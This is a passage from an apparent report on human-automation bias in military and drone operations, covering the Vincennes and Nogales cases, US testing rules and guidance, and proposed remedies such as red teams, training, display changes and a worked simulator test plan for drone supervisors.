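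A simulator test could distinguish crews who discount AEGIS data from crews who misread them. Testers could show crews the same climbing airliner and ask at intervals whether it was climbing or descending. A crew who answered "climbing" but still treated it as an attacker would be discounting the data, while a crew who answered "descending" would have misread them. Warning only half of the crews of an imminent attack would show how much the error depended on expectation. If warned crews misread the height far more often, a clearer display of whether the aircraft was climbing might help more than teaching crews when to trust AEGIS.

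### How the Army and Navy organised human control

Patriot and AEGIS can each identify a target, recommend an attack, or fire without human input. CSET's report compares them because the Army and Navy gave people very different roles in using them.

| | Army and Patriot | Navy and AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred arrangement | Automatic engagement by default | Decisions by people |
| Identification | Operators could leave it to the system | Several sailors took part, even when the system was in an autonomous mode |
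| Training | Criticised as rote drills | Stressed personal responsibility and the possibility of equipment failure |
| Error | Operators accepted false identifications | The crew reported the opposite of what the system showed |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can create a bias towards the machine or the human, and that neither approach prevents every disaster. The comparison shows that people's trust in automation depends on more than the degree of automation. It also shows that opposite biases can have the same result. Both groups fired on aircraft that posed no threat, so a tester who counted only wrongful attacks could not have distinguished over-trust from under-trust.

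The evidence that organisation caused the difference is weaker. The shootdowns happened 15 years apart in different conflicts, and one was by a ship in combat at sea. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it may reflect lessons from that disaster rather than what the crew had learned. A better comparison would give crews from both services the same simulated attacks under each set of rules.

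The manual also shows why scepticism about equipment does not necessarily make a crew cautious about firing. It warned that IFF might malfunction, and told sailors to get as many air units as possible onto an aircraft that gave no response. But if time was short and the correct response did not come, they had to assume the aircraft was hostile. In signal detection terms, this rule set a low threshold for calling an aircraft hostile. An airliner whose response failed to get through would have been in danger even from a crew who knew that the equipment was unreliable.

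### Why accidents are poor evidence of how common a bias is

Investigators see mainly the cases that ended badly. Suppose automation gives a wrong identification to 1,000 crews, 950 reject it, and the other 50 shoot down a friendly aircraft. Anyone who read only the 50 accident reports would find that every crew had followed the automation, though only 5 per cent of the 1,000 did. The same selection affects cases of under-trust, because a pilot who correctly overrides failing software usually prevents an accident, and the files therefore contain mostly the overrides that went wrong.

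Comparisons between accidents leave out the uneventful cases needed to judge whether a factor is linked to accidents. If pilots skipped the checklist in 80 per cent of console-switching accidents but also in 80 per cent of uneventful switches, the figures would show no link between skipping it and having an accident. At Nogales, the recorded lever position leaves little doubt about why the engine stopped, but one crash cannot show how many other pilots would have made the same mistake.

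Hindsight makes these mistakes look easier to avoid than they were. Someone who reads the Nogales report knows from the first page that the engine stopped because of a lever, and can pick out the one warning that mattered. The pilot had two minutes to deal with a frozen console, an unfamiliar aircraft, and several warnings that sounded the same. Similarly, everyone who studies the Vincennes disaster already knows that the aircraft was an airliner.

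Diagnosing bias requires a judgement about what the operator should have concluded from the available information. Investigators could get a fairer judgement by showing the recorded displays to qualified reviewers who do not know the outcome, stopping at the moment of decision to ask what they would do. They should mix in recordings of similar events that ended safely, since people who know they are watching an accident will look for the mistake. If most of the reviewers also thought the second console at Nogales had frozen, it would be hard to call the pilot's belief a bias.

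A single accident also rarely separates bias from other causes. At Nogales, a lever with one function, a distinctive engine alarm, an instructor in the room or a completed checklist might each have saved the aircraft, so the crash alone cannot show which change would prevent the most accidents. A simulator experiment could compare the first two by giving some crews the single-function lever, others the distinctive alarm, others both, and the rest the original console.

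Secrecy removes some of the evidence that could distinguish between possible causes of an accident. When it released the report on WK050, the Ministry of Defence (2019) withheld some information to protect relations with other countries and a contractor's commercial interests. The NTSB had trouble getting information about the Nogales crash even though it was the official investigator. It could not assess a proposal, made after the crash, to block transfers of control between consoles when their levers were in different positions, because neither the manufacturer nor the border agency had released the design details it had asked for.

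Incidents without serious consequences can fill some of these gaps, because they include cases in which people noticed the problem and recovered. The Coast Guard's engine failure in 2004 revealed the same hazard as the Nogales crash without the loss of an aircraft. In December 2025, a navigation module fault caused a drone on a test flight over Salisbury Plain to lose navigational control and leave its permitted area. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the crew ended the flight after confirming that the drone was over a safe area. The operator then added a clear alert for the remote pilot and a way to switch to other navigation sources. Repeating the fault with pilots who do not expect it would show whether they notice the alert in time.

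## Methods proposed to reduce bias before deployment

The operator of the drone that strayed over Salisbury Plain added a clear alert after the incident. Governments, researchers and analysts have proposed ways to find and fix such weaknesses before an aircraft enters service. Some proposals change how testers work, and others change the training or the display. Most seem sensible, but few are supported by an experiment showing that they reduce bias.

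### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It commits the department to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities", but does not define bias or set an acceptable level of it. That clause concerns the software; for operators, the directive requires displays that trained people can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The military services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement. A programme could probably meet all these requirements without measuring how often operators follow wrong advice from the system.

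A Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, still need realistic testing but are exempt from this review, even if the software finds, ranks and points out the candidate targets. Commission errors matter a great deal for these weapons because the operator's decision may be the only protection against a wrong label. The directive doesn't cover unarmed aircraft, but the department's guidebook for developmental testers recommends applying the same principles to them.

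The guidebook also summarises the legally non-binding 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which 58 countries have endorsed, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not Russia, China or India. The Declaration calls on states to minimise unintended bias and to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits. The Declaration's own text gives automation bias as one reason for that training. The guidebook concludes from the Declaration that testers should cover the most dangerous uses as well as the most common ones, which is good advice for finding biases that appear only in rare conditions.

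Civil aircraft come under different rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes software that assists a person from software that works in a team with a person. It divides teaming into cooperation, where the software does tasks assigned in advance, and collaboration, where the person and software share a picture of the situation and can reassign tasks during the work. A delivery drone that keeps to its route and raises alerts would be closer to cooperation.

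CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the US Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes its aim as to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing. Tests of operators are an obvious place to save time, because they need trained people and many hours in a simulator.

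Under the 2023 directive, the Pentagon's operational test office oversees standards for realistic tests, including what data testers must collect, and approves test plans for major programmes. The Pentagon cut that office's staff by about half in 2025, which leaves fewer people to check whether a proposed test could detect bias.

An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gives some idea of how well programmes follow guidance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps to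 teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring is worrying because complacency that builds up over months of use will not appear in a short test.

### What the testing guidebook recommends

The guidebook's chapter on teaming explains why its measures of human-autonomy teams are still immature. Current measures do not capture how well people and machines work as partners. The software may behave differently between scenarios, so an operator's response in one test may not predict the response in another. Programmes often have little money for measuring human performance. Testers also have few experienced operators whose habits could guide them.

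It recommends measuring three things in addition to using questionnaires. The first is whether operator and software have clear roles, especially when one hands control to the other. The second is situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A drone supervisor might perceive that a drone is off its route, understand that its navigation has failed, and predict that it will reach an airfield in two minutes. The third is whether operator and software pass each other the necessary information in time. Testers should repeat these measurements under different levels of stress, workload and fatigue.

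The guidebook's advice depends on the operator's role. If the operator is in the loop, testers should check that the display explains the system's recommendations well enough for an informed decision. If the operator is on the loop, testers should check that the system detects problems and raises alerts, and that the operator responds. This advice leaves out the case where the system misses a problem and the operator has to notice it without an alert, which is when omission errors happen. A test that followed the advice literally could give a good score to operators who never look at the map until an alert sounds.

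#### Recording the software's decisions

Cognitive instrumentation means building tools into the software to record what it sensed, how it represented its surroundings and how it reached a decision. This would give testers the record they need to tell an error of perception from an error of reasoning or selection.

The recordings can also help with operator bias. If they include how uncertain the software was at each moment, testers can compare that with how often the operator checked its output. An operator with calibrated trust would check more often when the software was less certain, provided the display gave some sign of the uncertainty.

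These tools are expensive and hard to add late in development, so developers need to plan for them from the start. They can also produce more data than testers can analyse, and the guidebook warns that the tools may not be enough to explain the decisions of AI components. It lists no established tools for the method and refers readers to research on explainable AI instead.

#### Mixing real and simulated aircraft

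Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real equipment, simulators operated by people, and computer models. Testers begin mostly with models and replace them with simulators and real equipment as the system matures. In the delivery service, for example, a supervisor might watch one real drone and five simulated ones on the same display. Testers could then send a simulated drone towards an airport without endangering anyone, while the real drone kept the supervisor's job realistic.

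Mixing simulated drones with real ones is probably the guidebook's most useful method for studying bias, since it lets researchers test dangerous faults in a fairly realistic setting. It works only if supervisors cannot tell which drones are simulated. If the simulated drones fly more smoothly or their video looks artificial, supervisors may learn to watch them more closely or stop caring what happens to them.

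#### Looking for hazards before the flight

The guidebook's best evidence concerns a method called system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each control action could be unsafe. An action could be missing, wrong, too early, too late, too short or too long. They then work out what might cause each unsafe action.

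In a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, a team applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft had gone through its mandatory safety processes. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Some handovers between person and software were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe was possibly unsafe. The team did not compare the method with another kind of review, so a second look by any group of experts might have found many of the same problems. The case study also does not measure whether operators made fewer errors afterwards. Still, the method is a good way to choose which faults to plant in a test.

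### Testing how people and software share the work

Singh and Szajnfarber argue that testers should compare different ways of dividing a task between a person and software, instead of testing only the software. They simulated a ground vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the road ahead, and varied whether a person or the software judged if the road was clear and which of them chose the route. The software was faster than the person but less consistent, as its accuracy varied greatly with the terrain.

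In some arrangements, the person had to approve the software's judgement. In others, the software could override the person, or the person could veto a route. Changing only the arrangement significantly changed the results, although the technical performance stayed the same. The results of some combinations did not fall between those of the person alone and the software alone, so a tester could not have predicted them by testing each separately. Enlarging the map also changed how some arrangements compared with others, even with the same density of mines.

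However, the people in these simulations were models too. In one arrangement, the simulated approver lowered the confidence it required from the software after each correct decision, and raised that threshold by 20 per cent after the vehicle hit a mine. This is a simple model of trust rising and falling. Because the researchers wrote the rule themselves, the simulation can show what would happen if operators behaved this way, but not whether they do. It can help in choosing which arrangements to test with real operators, who are far more expensive than simulated ones.

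### Red teams that can stop a release

A red team looks for weaknesses by acting as an attacker. The Small Wars Journal article on "algorithmic fratricide" proposes red teams that look for bias in military AI and have the authority to block its deployment. These teams would test how the software handles allied and captured vehicles, degraded sensors and deliberate deception. The article says that at present, a programme manager can read a red team's findings, declare the risk acceptable and field the system anyway.

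The article reports no trial of such a team. It argues mainly by analogy with computer security, where it says red teams already have this authority. The power to block a release would make the team's findings harder to ignore. But a determined attacker can break almost any system, so the team needs a standard, written in advance, for what counts as failure. Without one, it may block every release or be pressured to let them all through.

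The proposed team also lacks experts in human performance. The article lists only data scientists, operational planners, coalition liaison officers and specialists in electronic warfare. Such a team might find that the software confuses two types of tank, but miss that operators accept its label even when a radio message contradicts it. The team should include people who know how to mislead operators as well as models.

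Programme managers may object that the testing takes too long. The article answers that testing takes weeks, while a friendly-fire incident would halt operations for months. This is plausible, but the argument depends on how many incidents the red teams would prevent, which the article doesn't estimate.

### Training with wrong advice

The same article recommends training exercises in which the AI gives plausible but flawed advice. These should have some effect, since people in a simulator tend to become more watchful after a single failure. Nobody knows how long the effect would last in service, where operators might see correct advice for months. The West Point study could not establish that training explained the cadets' results.

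A more serious problem is that people may learn to distrust the aid in general. For example, if an aid gives 1,000 identifications and 100 are wrong, operators might accept half as many of the wrong ones after training but reject three times as many of the right ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (of 100) | 40 | 20 |
| Correct advice rejected (of 900) | 45 | 135 |
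| Total errors | 85 | 155 |

The training halved automation bias but nearly doubled total errors, so a test that measured only automation bias would miss the overall increase. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this training helps only when the aid is wrong more than a third of the time. The exercises should therefore mix good and bad advice in roughly realistic proportions, and trainers should score both kinds of error.

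A remedy may also reduce over-trust but leave algorithm aversion unchanged, because the two can have different causes. For instance, showing the map more prominently would help operators catch a conflict that the software missed, but it would not help someone who rejects correct alerts because the previous version of the software was unreliable.

### Changing what the operator sees

It is easy to tell operators how reliable an aid was in testing, but this may not be enough, since the students in Skitka's study relied too much on their monitor even though they knew it could fail. The figures should also be broken down by condition. A supervisor would find "right 95 per cent of the time by day and 60 per cent at dusk" much more useful than "right 90 per cent of the time".

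The Small Wars Journal article suggests adding a margin of error to the confidence score, such as "92% confident with ±15% calibration error". Taken literally, that range runs from 77 to an impossible 107 per cent, and an operator with a few seconds to decide would struggle to use it. The article also suggests showing when the sensors were last updated and which signatures remain unverified, which would give the operator specific reasons for doubt. A plain instruction such as "unreliable at dusk: check the map" might work better than either, and testers could compare all three in an afternoon.

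#### Explanations

Software that gives reasons for its advice can in principle help the operator spot bad reasoning, but Ziadeh and Knoche's review found several studies in which people showed automation bias despite the AI's explanations. An explanation can even make wrong advice more convincing. For example, software might label an aircraft hostile because it has swept wings, sent no identification code and is flying towards the ship. All three could be true of a friendly fighter with a damaged radio, and a pilot who sees three accurate reasons may be more willing to attack than one who sees only the label.

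Explanations are more likely to help if they direct the operator to independent evidence. For example, the message "No identification code received; last radio contact four minutes ago" could prompt the operator to try the radio again. Testers should measure how often operators accept wrong advice with and without the explanation, since asking operators whether the explanation helped would not reveal how often they do so.

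#### Prompts and effort

A display can also prompt the operator to check. In one version, the operator must enter an answer before seeing the software's. This suits identification tasks, which have a clear moment for the prompt, but it doesn't work for a silent aid, where no such moment arises. With a silent aid, the display could instead prompt the supervisor at irregular intervals to confirm each drone's position. If the prompts come too often, supervisors will probably start pressing "confirm" without looking, so testers need to record whether supervisors opened the map as well as whether they answered.

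Engineers can also make an aid's mistakes easier to correct. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Labelling data is very different from supervising aircraft, but the sample is far larger than in any of the drone experiments, and the remedy is simple. If a pilot can accept an identification with one button but needs three menus to reject it, engineers should let the pilot reject it with one button too. They should also make the aid easy to check. At Nogales, finding out that the engine had stopped took more effort than it should have.

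Making it easier to reject advice could also lead people to reject more correct advice. Engineers should therefore test the new controls with both correct and incorrect advice.

### Using brain signals when the aid is wrong

A more unusual idea is to recover what operators saw from their brain activity, even if the aid's advice has changed their minds. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 17 people in virtual reality. Participants saw the view from a drone flying over open country and decided whether each object on the ground was a target. A marker around the object was red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants knew the AI could be wrong. They had two and a half seconds to answer and then rated their confidence.

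Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity before each answer, and a classifier converted this activity into a confidence score. The researchers then grouped the recorded answers into simulated teams. The table shows the accuracy of teams of eight in poor light.

| How the team reached its answer | AI right | AI wrong | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 99.0% | 42.6% | 89.4% |
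| Brain signals alone | about 96% | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Stated confidence and brain signals | 99.6% | 63.2% | 93.3% |

The figure of 96 per cent is calculated from the others, which imply that the AI was wrong in about 17 per cent of these trials. Adding people to a team did not protect it from the AI's errors, because the same wrong marker misled them all. When the AI was wrong, majority votes were slightly less accurate in teams of eight than in teams of two.

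Baker and colleagues emphasise the 26-point gain from using brain signals alone when the AI is wrong. But that method scores about 3 points lower than a majority vote when the AI is right, so it is better overall only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in ten. For a dependable AI, combining brain signals with stated confidence looks better, since it beat the majority vote in both situations. The best individual in each team did even better when the AI was wrong, at 82.6 per cent. Finding out what those people do differently, and teaching it, might achieve more than measuring brain signals.

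The evidence is weaker than it looks. The over 11.7 million simulated decisions come from regrouping the same 17 people into 39,202 possible teams, each judging the same 300 objects. Only about 26 of the objects in poor light had a wrong marker. The researchers also treat 50 per cent as chance, but 60 per cent of the objects were not targets. If wrong markers were equally common on targets and non-targets, a team that always answered "not a target" would have got about 60 per cent right, not far below 68 per cent.

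It is also unclear why the method worked. The paper concludes that participants' visual systems had registered the object correctly even when they followed the AI. One passage attributes the classifier's success in poor light mainly to signals from the visual areas at the back of the head, about a quarter of a second after the marker appeared, while another attributes it to signs of mental effort further forward. Because every object had a marker, the experiment cannot show how well the participants would have done without the AI.

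The researchers have not yet tried the method in real time, and the participants did not fly the drone. A delivery service with one supervisor could not combine signals from several people, and even pairs reached only 61 per cent accuracy when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest using the signals to trigger a request to think again, which seems more realistic than using them to make the decision. At that accuracy, though, many of the requests would be false alarms.

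### When the software changes

An effective remedy may stop working after a software update. Suppose a drone's collision warning misses 5 per cent of conflicts and the supervisor overlooks 20 per cent of those, so that 1 per cent of all conflicts go unnoticed. An update cuts the software's misses to 2 per cent. The supervisor sees fewer failures, checks less, and now overlooks 60 per cent of the conflicts the software misses. Although the software has improved, 1.2 per cent of all conflicts now go unnoticed.

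Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after a software change to confirm that critical safety features still work. It also requires another senior review if the algorithms differ substantially from those already approved. In the example, every safety feature would pass its tests. The Air Force's plan to move different vendors' software between aircraft makes this problem more likely.

Repeating a full test with operators after every update would be impractical. Testers can instead rerun the software alone on a fixed set of scenarios and compare its errors with those of the previous version. They should repeat the operator test if the pattern of errors has changed in any condition, and after any change to the alerts or the display.

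### A worked test plan

The following plan is for the delivery service with one supervisor and six drones. All its numbers are invented. The software uses cameras to detect other aircraft. When it predicts that one will pass too close, it raises an alert and recommends landing the drone at the nearest emergency site. The supervisor can accept or reject the recommendation. A separate receiver provides the data for a map of nearby aircraft, so a supervisor who looks at the map can discover any error in the test.

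#### Setting the limits

Testers first run the software alone and find that it misses 1 per cent of conflicts in daylight and 5 per cent at dusk. The company and the regulator agree that the supervisor and software together may leave no more than 3 per cent of conflicts unresolved in either condition.

A conflict can go unresolved in two ways. The software may miss it and the supervisor may miss it too, or the software may raise a correct alert that the supervisor rejects. If supervisors overlook up to 20 per cent of the software's misses and reject up to 2 per cent of correct alerts, the total at dusk is:

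(5% × 20%) + (95% × 2%) = 2.9%

The second part is larger, so the plan has to limit both. The company also decides that supervisors may obey at most 20 per cent of false alerts, because each needless landing loses a delivery and puts a drone somewhere unplanned.

#### Running the test

The testers recruit 120 trained supervisors who had no part in developing the system and randomly assign them to daylight or dusk. Each works two three-hour sessions in a simulator and receives 20 correct alerts and 10 false ones. The software misses one conflict near the end of the second session, too late to affect the other results.

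Half the supervisors in each condition receive all 10 false alerts from the same drone and are told that its camera is damaged. The other half receive the false alerts from all six drones. If supervisors judge each drone separately, those with one faulty drone should respond better to correct alerts from the other five. If they respond no better, they are probably judging all six as one system.

Another 20 supervisors in each condition do the same work without any alerts, to show how hard it is to notice the missed conflict on the map. The simulator records every time a supervisor opens the map. Supervisors who have worked out that the software is worse at dusk should open the map more often then.

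#### The pass rule

The system passes only if testers can be 95 per cent confident that each error rate is below its limit in each condition. The table gives the highest error count that would pass and a set of possible results.

| Error | Limit | Highest count that passes | Daylight | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooking the conflict the software missed | 20% | 6 of 60 | 5 | 30 |
| Rejecting a correct alert | 2% | 15 of 1,200 | 10 | 12 |
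| Obeying a false alert | 20% | 103 of 600 | 70 | 72 |

The system passes in daylight but fails at dusk, when half the supervisors overlooked the conflict. Their overall score at dusk would be 94 per cent, because only one of each supervisor's 31 decisions involved a missed conflict. If only 1 of the 20 unaided supervisors overlooked the same conflict, the map was clear enough and the aided supervisors were relying too much on the alerts. In daylight, they could also have noticed the other aircraft in the drone's video.

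The three limits work together. A supervisor who landed a drone at every alert would never reject a correct alert but would obey every false one. A supervisor who rejected every alert would never obey a false one but would also reject all the correct ones.

The counts in the last two rows are valid only if all the responses are independent, which they are not. One supervisor who ignores every alert could produce 20 rejections. Testers should therefore calculate the confidence limits by resampling supervisors, keeping each supervisor's responses together. This may lower the number of errors allowed for a pass.

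#### How many supervisors the plan needs

With 60 supervisors per condition, a system would meet the first limit 97 per cent of the time if its supervisors really overlook 5 per cent of misses, but only 3 per cent of the time if they overlook 20 per cent. A small company with only 14 supervisors per condition could meet the limit only if none of them overlooked the conflict, so a system with a true rate of 5 per cent would fail about half the time. The company could accept that risk, or propose a looser limit and fly only by day, when the software misses fewer conflicts.

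#### Fixing the problem and testing again

The company might prompt supervisors at dusk to check the map. It would then need 60 new supervisors to test this change, because the first group knows about the planted conflict. The new version has to meet all three limits again. If the prompt reduced overlooked conflicts from 30 to 4 but raised rejected correct alerts from 12 to 40, the system would still fail, because supervisors would have become too suspicious of the software.

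Once the system passes in the simulator, about ten supervisors should repeat the dusk session with real drones in the air and a simulated aircraft on the map and in the video. If they take much longer to notice the conflict than supervisors did in the simulator, the simulator results underestimate how long supervisors need. Independent evaluators should set the limits and score the results.

Six hours is still much shorter than a year in the job, and supervisors may get fewer than five alerts an hour in service. The company should therefore continue to plant occasional harmless misses after deployment, using simulated aircraft, as airport security does when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of bags. If supervisors start to overlook more of these misses, the company can retrain its staff or change the display before a real conflict goes unnoticed.
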